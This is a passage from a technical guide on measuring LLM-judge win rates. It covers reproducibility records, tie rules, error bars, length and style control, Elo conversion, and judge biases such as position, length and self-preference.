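A company can change a closed model without changing its name, or withdraw it. Lushtaku and colleagues point to OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o, the original judge for m-Arena-Hard, a multilingual version of Arena-Hard. Losing an opponent is less of a problem because a benchmark can store its answers. A judge has to read each new model's answers, so stored output can't replace it. If the judge is no longer available, a new judge has to score both the baseline and the new method, and neither score can be compared with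 older ones.

Anyone can keep a copy of an open model and run it again. Gemma 4 31B was the cheapest judge that Lushtaku and colleagues tested, and it agreed with people about as well as the best closed judge. It cost $0.25 per 1,000 verdicts through a hosting service, and 1,000 verdicts are enough to judge 500 prompts in both orders. Hosting makes an open judge's verdicts harder to reproduce, since the service may change its software or numerical precision. Running the judge locally avoids those changes, although calculations on graphics processors can still vary slightly between runs.

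It also helps to use a different model as the judge from the one that labelled the training pairs, since a method could otherwise raise its win rate by learning the labelling model's preferences. Viano and colleagues, for example, trained on ratings from GPT-4 and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

### Asking for a verdict or for scores

Some judges pick the better of two answers, while others give a score. AlpacaEval's judge produces a single token, and the software uses the probabilities of the two possible tokens, so a narrow preference counts for less than a clear one. Arena-Hard's judge writes its own answer first and then gives a verdict on the five-level scale. MT-Bench's judge normally scores each answer separately, so the order of answers can't affect the score, but the scores may not reflect small differences in quality.

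JudgeArena's default prompt shows the judge both answers and asks for a score from 0 to 10 for each. The program converts the scores $s_A$ and $s_B$ into a preference:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\sigma\big(0.3\,(s_A-s_B)\big)$$

A one-point lead gives a preference of 0.57, and a score of 10 against 0 gives only 0.95. If A scores 8 and B scores 7 on every prompt, averaging these preferences gives A a win rate of 57%, but counting wins gives 100%. A published win rate based on scores is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper says how it calculated the win rate from them.

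Asking the judge to reason before deciding has mixed effects. For the three similar models, Xu and colleagues found that reasoning increased the number of prompts on which all three verdicts stayed the same in both response orders from 217 to 301, but also increased the number with intransitive verdicts from 68 to 153. A checklist without written reasoning reduced the number with intransitive verdicts only slightly, from 68 to 64. For a direct comparison of two methods, less sensitivity to order probably matters more than transitivity.

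### What to record for a rerun

Someone who wants to repeat the evaluation needs:

- the benchmark version and the exact prompts, including a list of any left out;
- the opponent's full version name and its answers;
- the tested model's checkpoint, chat template, temperature, length limits and answers;
- the judge's full version name, numerical precision, hosting service, temperature, token limits and the date of the run;
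- the complete text of the judge's prompt;
- the order of the answers and the number of verdicts per pair;
- the rule for turning the judge's output into wins, losses and ties;
- the judge's output for every prompt;
- the software versions and the exact version of the evaluation code.

JudgeArena saves most of this automatically, along with hashes of the judge's prompt and of the list of test prompts. A hash is a short code that changes if the text changes. Comparing hashes can show that two runs used different prompts, but nobody can recover a lost prompt from its hash.

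Length limits are easy to overlook. In Lushtaku and colleagues' runs, 24% of EuroLLM-1.7B's answers and 6% of Qwen3.5-9B's stopped at the output limit, so the judge may have read unfinished answers. For models that reason before answering, the record should also show whether the judge saw the reasoning, which Lushtaku and colleagues removed.

An evaluation also needs a rule for missing verdicts. One of JudgeArena's example runs had 30 prompts, with 3 wins, 23 losses, 2 ties and 2 missing verdicts. The program left out the missing verdicts and counted each tie as half a win, so it reported a win rate of 4/28, or 14.3%. Counting the missing verdicts as losses would have given 4/30, or 13.3%.

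A paper can name the wrong opponent. Viano and colleagues' table of settings for RDPO and ML-RDPO gives the starting model as the opponent, but also lists that model's win rate as 15.1%, when it should score about 50% against itself. The opponent was probably GPT-4, but readers can't confirm this from the table alone.

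## Turning verdicts into a win rate with error bars

Judging produces a file of verdicts, usually two per prompt. To turn them into a result, the evaluator needs a rule for combining them and an estimate of how much chance could have changed the total.

### Two orders, one score per prompt

Judges often favour an answer because of its position, so evaluators usually have the judge compare each pair of answers twice, swapping the order. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, did this for 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena with five current judges. They counted a win only when both verdicts picked the same model, and a tie otherwise. Another common rule averages the two verdicts, scoring a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

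| Tested model's answer shown first | Shown second | Han and Kim's rule | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | Win | 1 | 1 |
| Win | Tie | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Win | Loss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tie | Tie | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tie | Loss | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Loss | Loss | 0 | 0 |

The rules differ only when exactly one of the two verdicts is a tie. The order of the verdicts within a row doesn't matter. Either rule is fine if the evaluator picks it in advance and uses it for every method.

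Under Han and Kim's rule, their judges produced ties on 12% to 22% of comparisons. Almost all of these came from verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped. Each judge declared a tie in both orders on about 1% of comparisons or fewer. A high tie rate therefore mostly indicates that the judge is sensitive to order, not that the answers are equally good.

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) suggests that taking the judge's more confident verdict won't settle a contradiction. Models in the study compared search results in both orders, and in about 75% of the contradictory cases their confidence was above 0.95 both times.

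Counting a tie as half a win makes the two models' win rates add up to 100%. Dropping ties does too, but it exaggerates the lead. With 300 wins, 205 losses and 300 ties, the win rate is 55.9% if ties count as half and 59.4% if the evaluator drops them.

### The sampling error of one win rate

Let $s_i$ be the combined score on prompt $i$, and $n$ the number of prompts. The win rate is the average $\bar s$, and its standard error is

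$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\bar s)^2}$$

The 95% interval is $\bar s\pm1.96\,\text{SE}$. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, justifies this formula by treating the prompts as a random draw from a much larger set of possible prompts. The interval then describes how the win rate would vary with other prompts of the same kind.

If every score is 0 or 1, the standard error is close to $\sqrt{\bar s(1-\bar s)/n}$. At a win rate of 50%, the interval is about ±3.5 points on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, ±4.4 on Arena-Hard's 500 and ±11 on MT-Bench's 80. Halving the interval takes four times as many prompts. When there are ties, the simpler formula makes the interval too wide. For 45% wins, 20% ties and 35% losses on 805 prompts, it gives ±3.4 points, while the full formula gives ±3.1.

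In both formulas, $n$ is the number of prompts, not the number of verdicts. Judging 805 prompts in both orders yields 1,610 verdicts, but the two verdicts on a prompt usually agree, so the second adds little information. If they agree 85% of the time and the win rate is 50%, the correct interval is ±3.2 points, whereas treating the 1,610 verdicts as independent would give ±2.4 points.

Related prompts cause the same problem. Miller gives the example of MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages each. Treating the 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, but the correct figure was 1.62. The prompts of m-Arena-Hard are also translations, so its intervals need the same correction. The remedy is to add up the deviations $s_i-\bar s$ within each group of related prompts before squaring:

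$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{groups}}\Big(\sum_{i\in\text{group}}(s_i-\bar s)\Big)^2}$$

### Comparing two methods on the same prompts

Suppose methods A and B face the same opponent on 805 prompts, with no ties. Both beat it on 250 prompts, A alone on 92, B alone on 68, and neither on 395. The win rates are 42.5% for A and 39.5% for B.

The difference between their scores is +1 on 92 prompts, −1 on 68 and 0 on the rest. Its average is 24/805, or 3.0 points, and its standard error is

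$$\frac{\sqrt{92+68-24^2/805}}{805}=1.57\text{ points}$$

The 95% interval is therefore 3.0 ± 3.1 points. It includes both zero and a 6-point lead for A, so the test shows neither that A is better nor that the methods are equally good. If the true rates matched these results, a test would need about 1,750 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

If we combined the two win rates' standard errors as if the methods had answered different prompts, the interval would be ±4.8 points. The paired interval is narrower because some prompts are easy for both methods and others hard for both, and subtracting the scores prompt by prompt removes this shared variation. Pairing requires no data beyond the verdicts on each prompt. The Python library *evalci* (2026) implements paired and clustered comparisons.

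*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb for papers that publish only the totals. Under this rule, the standard error of a paired difference is about as large as that of one model's score. In the example, the paired difference has a standard error of 1.57 points, close to the 1.74 points for one model's score. Wang derived the rule from more than 100,000 pairs of models, but only on tests with right answers, so it is a rough guide for win rates.

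Sampling several answers per prompt and averaging their scores can narrow the interval further. In one of Miller's examples, two thirds of the variance comes from the randomness of the answers and one third from the choice of prompts. Four answers per prompt would halve the variance, which would shrink an interval of ±3.1 to ±2.2. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature for this purpose, because it changes the model being tested and can even increase the variance between prompts.

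### What a bootstrap over prompts leaves out

A bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by simulation:

1. Draw 805 prompts at random from the 805, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Recompute both methods' win rates on this draw and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

For a plain average, the bootstrap gives nearly the same result as the formula, and Miller considers it unnecessary. The bootstrap is useful for statistics without a simple formula, such as a length-controlled win rate or an Elo score.

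The interval captures only the variation in whatever the evaluator resamples. Lushtaku and colleagues resampled prompts to estimate the uncertainty in a judge's agreement with people on single comparisons, but resampled models for the uncertainty in its ranking of 20 models. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the rank correlation with people was 0.72, with an interval from 0.36 to 0.91.

A bootstrap over prompts includes randomness that affects each prompt separately. If a judge gives inconsistent verdicts on close calls, that inconsistency is already part of the spread of the scores. The bootstrap leaves out variation from anything that shifts many scores together, such as the training seed, the choice of judge, the wording of the judge's prompt or a change in the judge between two dates. Wang makes the same distinction between seeds for sampling answers, which affect each question independently,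 and training seeds, which don't.

**Judge randomness.** Setting a judge's temperature to zero does not make its verdicts repeatable. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran judges ten times on identical answers at temperature zero. On AlpacaEval, two runs gave different verdicts on a comparison 0.2% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some newer judges also vary. Han and Kim judged about 500 comparisons three times, each time in both orders, and combined the verdicts from the two orders. The combined result was the same all three times on 81% of comparisons for GPT-6 Luna, 87% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 100% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

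These changes largely average out. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's changes were all between wins and losses, its 5.3% rate of change would contribute a standard error of about 0.6 points on 805 prompts, compared with 1.8 points for the win rate as a whole. Ayyagari measured this contribution directly with a two-level bootstrap, which draws prompts and then picks one of the ten verdicts for each. For a ranking of ten models on Arena-Hard, the table shows how many of the nine neighbouring pairs kept their order in fewer than 95% of the draws.

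| Judge | Varying prompts only | Varying judge runs only | Varying both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

Even a perfectly repeatable judge would leave most of the neighbouring pairs unresolved, so an evaluator with money for more verdicts should spend it on new prompts before repeating old ones.

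**Training seeds.** With one trained model per method, the interval applies to those two models, not to the losses that produced them. With $k$ models per method, all tested on the same prompts, an approximate standard error for the difference between the methods' averages is

$$\sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{prompts}}^2+2s^2/k}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the win rate between seeds. If $s$ were 1 point, the interval of ±3.1 in the example would widen to ±4.1 with one seed per method and ±3.3 with five. The formula errs slightly on the wide side, because the randomness of individual answers enters both terms. With only one seed, the data contain no estimate of $s$.

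**Choice of judge and wording.** Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judges score 4,676 Chatbot Arena comparisons, each using five wordings of the prompt. The quantity to estimate was the average over all fifteen combinations of judge and wording. In simulations with 100 comparisons, 95% intervals from a single combination contained this average about as often as they should. With 2,000 comparisons, they contained it only 78% of the time, because more data narrow the interval around one combination's result without bringing that result closer to the average.

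Messing recommends running a small pilot with several judges and wordings to find out whether the choice of judge or the choice of wording matters more, and then averaging over that one. Two or three judges are too few for a good estimate of how much judges in general differ. When comparing two losses, reporting each judge's result separately is more informative than averaging them.

### The regression behind length-controlled AlpacaEval

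Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, wanted to know what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the opponent's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For tested model $m$, opponent $b$ and prompt $x$, the probability that the tested model wins is

$$\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\big(d/\text{sd}(d)\big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

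- The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the opponent.
- In the length term, $d$ is the tested model's answer length minus the opponent's, and sd(d) is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function flattens out, so the step from one to two standard deviations longer matters much less than the step from zero to one. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length goes together with winning for this pair of models.
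- In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ measures how difficult the prompt is for the opponent, and $\psi_m-\psi_b$ how much the tested model's chances depend on that difficulty. This term makes the other estimates more precise.

The length-controlled win rate leaves out the length term and averages over the prompts:

$$W_{\text{LC}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

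Suppose the model term is −0.2, $\phi$ is 0.6 and the instruction term is zero. If the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's, the length term is 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.46 and the predicted win probability is 56%. Without the length term, it is 45%.

Dubois and colleagues estimated the difficulties $\gamma_x$ once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and then fit the other coefficients separately for each model. Adding a new model therefore leaves the old scores unchanged. A model still scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a win rate of 60% into 40%. To bootstrap the length-controlled rate, the evaluator must refit the model's coefficients on every resample.

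Setting the length term to zero assumes that the other terms would stay the same if the answers had a different length. But the regression estimates the effect of length from answers whose length nobody controlled. If a model writes longer answers on the prompts it handles well, $\phi$ absorbs some of its real advantage. And if its answers are nearly always longer than the opponent's, there are few comparisons at equal length, so the result depends heavily on the curve chosen for the length effect.

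### How well length control works

Dubois and colleagues tested the adjustment in three ways:

- **Changing the verbosity.** They asked models for concise or detailed answers. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, and its length-controlled rate from 41.9% to 51.6%.
- **Comparing with people.** Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The bootstrap p-value for this improvement was 0.07, so it is suggestive but not conclusive.
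- **Trying to cheat.** They cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, keeping those that were much better than the opponent's and about as long. An unprotected regression blamed the losses on length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A mild penalty on $\phi$, which the benchmark now uses, reduced this to 12.2%.

The adjustment helped in the first test, but concise answers still scored 8 points below standard ones after it was applied. Either the adjustment is incomplete or the concise answers left out something useful, and we can't tell which from the win rate.

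Longer answers often contain more useful information. For example, an answer that lists all six of a drug's side effects is longer than one that lists three, and better. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits the win rate into qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, and the amount of information, which does. The regression used for length-controlled win rate has a single length term, so it can't remove credit for padding without also removing credit for useful detail. A loss that teaches a model to give more complete answers may therefore raise its length-controlled win rate only slightly.

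As a check, Ayyagari used two other adjustments, one that kept only the prompts on which the two answers differed in length by at most 25% and one that used a simpler logistic regression. Three judges preferred Qwen3-Next-80B to the larger Qwen3-235B, and the order stayed the same after both adjustments, so length doesn't explain it. The same judges also ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were 43% shorter, but the order of those two models after adjustment depended on the judge and the method.

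### Raw and length-controlled results side by side

Sun's 2026 results on AlpacaEval 2 show how much the choice of measure can matter. AlphaDPO is a variant of SimPO, and DPOP is Sun's own method.

| Starting model | Method | Raw win rate | Length-controlled | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | DPO | 39.5% | 41.8% | 1,909 |
| | SimPO | 37.7% | 44.0% | 1,763 |
| | AlphaDPO | 33.1% | 41.5% | 1,675 |
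| | DPOP | 47.6% | 46.4% | 2,057 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | DPO | 70.4% | 66.9% | 1,900 |
| | SimPO | 66.1% | 73.1% | 1,754 |
| | AlphaDPO | 65.3% | 74.9% | 1,682 |
| | DPOP | 73.8% | 78.2% | 1,970 |

For both starting models, the raw win rate ranks the four methods by the length of their answers. After length control, DPOP stays first, but on Gemma the order of the other three reverses. On Llama, DPOP's lead over SimPO shrinks from 9.9 points to 2.3.

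The table has no error bars. Wang's rule of thumb suggests an interval of about ±3.4 points for raw differences on Llama, so DPO's raw lead over SimPO of 1.8 points isn't established. Its length-controlled deficit of 2.2 points probably isn't either. On Gemma, DPO's raw lead and length-controlled deficit both look too large to be due to chance in the choice of prompts. Which method is better on Gemma therefore depends on whether the extra length of DPO's answers is worth having, and someone has to read them to judge that.

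A model's mean answer length isn't enough to predict how far length control will move its win rate. The opponent on this benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo, has a mean length of 2,049. The DPO model trained from Gemma writes shorter answers on average, yet length control lowers the DPO model's win rate by 3.5 points. This can happen because the regression uses the lengths on each prompt, which the two averages don't capture.

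### Style control

Chatbot Arena applies the same idea to human votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add four style terms to the Bradley–Terry model that ranks the chatbots:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\Big(\theta_A-\theta_B+\sum_{j=1}^{4}c_jz_j\Big)$$

$\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the models' strengths. The features $z_j$ compare the two answers' length in tokens and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists, and the coefficients $c_j$ measure how much each feature affects the vote. The length feature starts as the difference between the two token counts divided by their sum, so a 20-token gap gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40. Ranking models by $\theta$ alone amounts to setting all the style differences to zero.

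Length had by far the largest effect. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each tested model, whereas style control estimates one effect for all models. A shared coefficient is estimated from far more comparisons and is harder for a single developer to manipulate, but it assumes that length helps every model equally. Both methods rely on observational data, in which length and quality can share a cause. Li and colleagues give the example of a written-out chain of reasoning, which makes an answer to a hard question both longer and better.

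For a direct comparison of two training methods, it is enough to fit one logistic regression that predicts the verdict from a constant and the style differences. Applying the logistic function σ to the constant gives the style-controlled win rate.

### From win rate to Elo

Elo scores express the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. If model A's score is Δ points above model B's, A's expected win rate against B is

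$$W=\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta=400\,\log_{10}\frac{W}{1-W}$$

| Win rate | 50% | 53% | 56% | 60% | 73.3% | 84.5% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo difference | 0 | 21 | 42 | 70 | 176 | 295 | 512 |

The gap of 176 points is DPO's gain in the tuning study by Mahadik and colleagues.

Converting a win rate to Elo widens the error bars more the further the win rate is from 50%. On 805 prompts, a win rate of 50% ± 3.5 points corresponds to 0 ± 24 Elo points. A win rate of 95% is uncertain by only ±1.5 points, but the corresponding Elo interval runs from about 463 to 577. A large Elo gap from a one-sided comparison is therefore very imprecise.

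Converting Elo points to win rates also helps in reading claims about rankings. Messing estimates how much a developer gains by testing 27 variants of a model and publishing only the best. With one judge, one wording, and typically about 160 comparisons per model, the expected gain is 56 Elo points (a 58% win rate), even if the variants are equally good. Averaging over three judges and five wordings reduces the gain to 32 points (55%).

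### When a Bradley–Terry fit misleads

For two models, an Elo difference is the win rate converted to a different scale. With three or more, Elo fitting finds the set of scores, one per model, that best matches all the comparisons. A tie can count as half a win for each model. Han and Kim also add half an imaginary win for each model in every pair, because a model that never lost would otherwise have an infinite score.

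Fitting a single score to each model can hide the result of the comparison that matters. If a new method beats DPO on 56% of prompts but does worse than DPO against other opponents, the fit will shrink or reverse its lead. Wang makes a similar point about error bars: two models' separate intervals can overlap even when a paired comparison clearly separates them. Models trained from the same starting point may give very similar answers, so the difference between them is much more certain than the difference between either one and a less similar model.

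The fit also assumes that verdicts become more consistent as the gap in quality grows. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) tests this by counting cycles among three items. If items are evenly spaced in quality, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the share of triples that form cycles falls as items are added, because more of the triples contain items that are far apart. With three language models as judges and data from assessments of homeless people's needs, the share stayed roughly constant. This task is very different from comparing chatbot answers, but the result shows that a judge can be inconsistent even when items are not close in quality.

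Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to a judge's probabilities can work worse than fitting them only to the winners it picks. *Who can we trust?* (2026) compared the two methods for ranking summaries with small open judges, and using only the winners often worked as well or better. For one DeepSeek model, the average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.36 with winners and 0.33 with probabilities.

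An evaluator can check the fit by comparing its predicted win rate for each pair with the observed one. If the prediction for the new method against DPO lies outside the interval from their direct comparison, the direct win rate is the figure to report.

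## Measuring the judge's errors

Error bars account for chance but not for a judge's consistent mistakes, such as favouring longer answers. An evaluator can find such mistakes by changing one feature that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answers, and counting how many verdicts change.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, separated such changes from a judge's ordinary inconsistency by sending every original prompt twice and subtracting the changes due to repetition. For example, if swapping the answers changes 12% of verdicts and repeating the prompt changes 4%, the order accounts for 8 percentage points. They tested five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and two from 2024.

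### Position bias

On pairs from public preference datasets, swapping the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance for the 2026 judges, compared with 37 and 21 for the two older judges. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that position bias has almost disappeared from new judges. It remains in typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing any text, where swapping the answers changed up to 24 in 100 verdicts.

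Other recent measurements are less reassuring. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges had to pick the better of two summaries, without ties. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed the verdict on 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120B and on 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. *BayesJudge* (2026), also on summaries, counted 908 comparisons in which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order. In 794 of them the judge chose whichever summary came second, and in one it chose whichever came first. The same model had only a slight position preference on the chat questions of MT-Bench, choosing one position about 54% of the time, so a judge can pass a position test on one task and fail it on another.

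Position matters more when the answers are close in quality. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had thirteen judges compare answers from six models of different strength (the easy pairs), then six answers all from Gemini 2.5 Flash (the hard pairs). Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, gave conflicting verdicts when the answers were swapped on 7% of the easy pairs and 25% of the hard ones. Human verdicts conflicted on 14.5% and 33%, but different people judged the two orders, so these figures include disagreement between people.

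Answers from two models that share a starting point and differ only in their training loss are likely to resemble the hard pairs. The evaluator should therefore measure how often the judge reverses its verdict when answers from the two methods being compared are shown in the opposite order. Ayyagari ran a swap test only on two models of clearly different quality and otherwise always showed the opponent's answer first. Ayyagari acknowledges that a position preference could have shifted win rates between closely matched models.

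Reversals can also come from random errors. If a judge picks a given answer with probability $p$ in either order, and its two verdicts are independent, it reverses with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found reversals on 55.4% of pairs with a panel of older open models, and on 78.8% with Gemma 2, so randomness alone can't explain them. When the rate is below 50%, it helps to check how often the judge picks the first answer, because random errors leave that share at 50% once every pair has appeared in both orders. The panel picked the first answer 78% of the time.

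Judging each pair in both orders cancels a constant preference for one position, but it discards information. If a method would win 60% of comparisons and 30% of pairs become ties because the verdict reverses with the order, its measured win rate is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 50% = 57%. Position bias can therefore hide a real difference between two methods even after averaging.

### Steady verdicts are not enough

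*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three benchmarks. The table shows two measures for five of the judges on MT-Bench. Repeat agreement is 1 if the judge always gives the same verdict when given the same prompt again. The last column gives the share of verdicts for the position the judge favours, where 50% means no preference.

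| Judge | Repeat agreement | Favoured position |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 69.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 50.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 50.2% |

Qwen 3 8B gave the most repeatable verdicts of any judge in the study but also had the strongest position bias. The two can occur together because a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. GPT-5.4 is newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro but has a much stronger position bias. However, Norman and colleagues turned off reasoning for GPT-5.4 and several other judges, which might behave differently with it on.

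A judge's rank also depends on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. (The paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but its table shows this shift of 15.) The judges' MT-Bench scores are close together, so small differences can move a judge several places. The gap on JudgeBench is too large to dismiss as a small difference in scores, and an evaluator who needs a judge for mathematics or code shouldn't choose one by its MT-Bench rank.

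### Length preference now runs in both directions

Early judges tended to favour longer answers, but Norman and colleagues report that this bias has nearly vanished. For every judge they tested, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers was below 0.011. Studies from 2023 had attributed 20–40% of the variance in verdicts to such effects.

These correlations are suspiciously small. With about 2,400 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of 0.01 to 0.02 even if length had no effect, but 17 of the 21 values are below 0.005. The calculation may have cancelled a real effect, for instance by pooling both orders without matching each verdict to the longer answer. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had to correct a similar error that made a position preference look like a length preference.

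Soumik avoided the problem with a controlled test, using a model to expand 50 answers to nearly three times their length without adding facts, then asking five judges to compare each longer version with its original. The score below is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

| Judge | Preference for the padded answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
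| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With only 50 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o could easily have no true preference, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 clearly have one. On 25 other pairs, where the shorter answer was cut off partway, all five judges usually chose the complete one, so even the judges that favoured padding could recognise useful detail.

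The judges from 2026 seem to have shifted towards preferring shorter answers. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer in a pair, all five judges rejected it too often, although the prompt told them to ignore length. Some of these rejections may have been reasonable, because the better answer was supposed to be the clearer one and padding may have made it less clear. The direction of a judge's length preference still matters when two methods write answers of different lengths. A judge like Llama 3.3 would tend to favour a DPO model over a SimPO model, which usually writes less, and a judge that penalises padding would do the opposite. Length control reduces this effect, and a padding test shows whether the judge prefers longer or shorter answers.

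The judges from 2026 also marked down better answers with an emotional tone or an invented citation. In Soumik's tests, formatting had a larger effect than either position or length.

### Preference for a judge's own answers

A judge that picks its own answer may be biased, or its answer may be better. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten recent judges. On raw scores, Kimi K2.6 rated its own outputs 1.09 points higher than others' and Qwen3.6-35B rated its own 0.90 points lower, but the apparent self-preference disappeared in a controlled comparison.

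Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, introduced a control for measuring self-preference. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or worse and measured how often the judge still chose it. They then replaced that answer with an equally wrong or inferior one from another model. If the judge chooses both equally often, it is uncertain about the question and has no special preference for its own writing. For Llama 3.1 8B on AlpacaEval, this control reduced the measured self-preference from 39 points to 7. Across four earlier studies they reproduced, uncertainty explained about 90% of the effect on average, and about half the findings lost statistical significance.

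When answers have similar scores, some judges favour their own and others favour those of other models. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared only answers that two other models had scored within 0.25 points of each other out of 10. They measured how often a judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted the rate at which it chose one particular answer when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat had rates of 74% and 43%, so it favoured its own answers by 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had rates of 19% and 42%, so it favoured other models' answers by 23 points. Llama 3.2 3B appeared neutral only because it almost never chose the same answer in both orders.

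These results depend on the two models that scored quality, whose scores correlated at only 0.66. If both overrated Claude's answers, Claude would look biased against itself. The measured bias can also depend on whether judges rank answers or score them against a rubric. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges did. One judge, Terra, ranked its own answers above 93.7% of its competitors' answers, yet gave them fewer rubric points than the other judges did.

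### Preference for related models

In most comparisons of training losses, the judge isn't one of the tested models, but it may belong to the same family as one of them. Awuni and colleagues had judges from four model families each assess answers from all four. The difference between a judge's support for its own family and its support for the others mostly reflected the quality of the answers. By this measure, the Qwen judge favoured its own family by 16 points and the Yi judge showed no bias, but Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's were the weakest.

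A better measure keeps the answers fixed and changes the judge. If $P(j,f)$ is the share of comparisons that judge family $j$ awards to answers from family $f$, the family preference is

$$P(f,f)-\text{the average of }P(j,f)\text{ over the other judges}$$

The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7%, while the other three judges averaged 42.1%. This 7.6-point gap is the same as Qwen's. The judges from all four families favored their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. These models date from 2024, so newer families may differ.

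Familiar wording probably explains much of the family effect. For each judge, text from its own family was about twice as predictable per token as other text, and adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

When two methods start from the same SFT model, a judge's preference for that model's family helps both and mostly cancels, unless one method moves the model closer to the judge's style. In the Olmo 3 pairs described earlier, for example, Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen answer. Training with a supervised term on the chosen answers would bring the model closer to Qwen's style than plain DPO, which can widen its margin mostly by making the rejected answers less likely. A Qwen judge should therefore favour the model trained with the supervised term, even if people liked both models' answers equally.

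### Preference leakage

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the judge, or a related model, also produced the training data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts and trained a separate student model on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the students against each other.

The leakage score is the amount by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both teachers, divided by that average. Suppose two equally good students each win 60% of the time when their own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does. The average is 50%, so the leakage score is 10/50, or 20%. The table converts the scores for a Mistral 7B student into the win rates that two equally good students would have. Except in the last row, the students learned from the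 teachers' answers through supervised training.

| Relation between the judge and the source of the data | Leakage score | Win rate with the related judge | With the other judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% | 62% | 38% |
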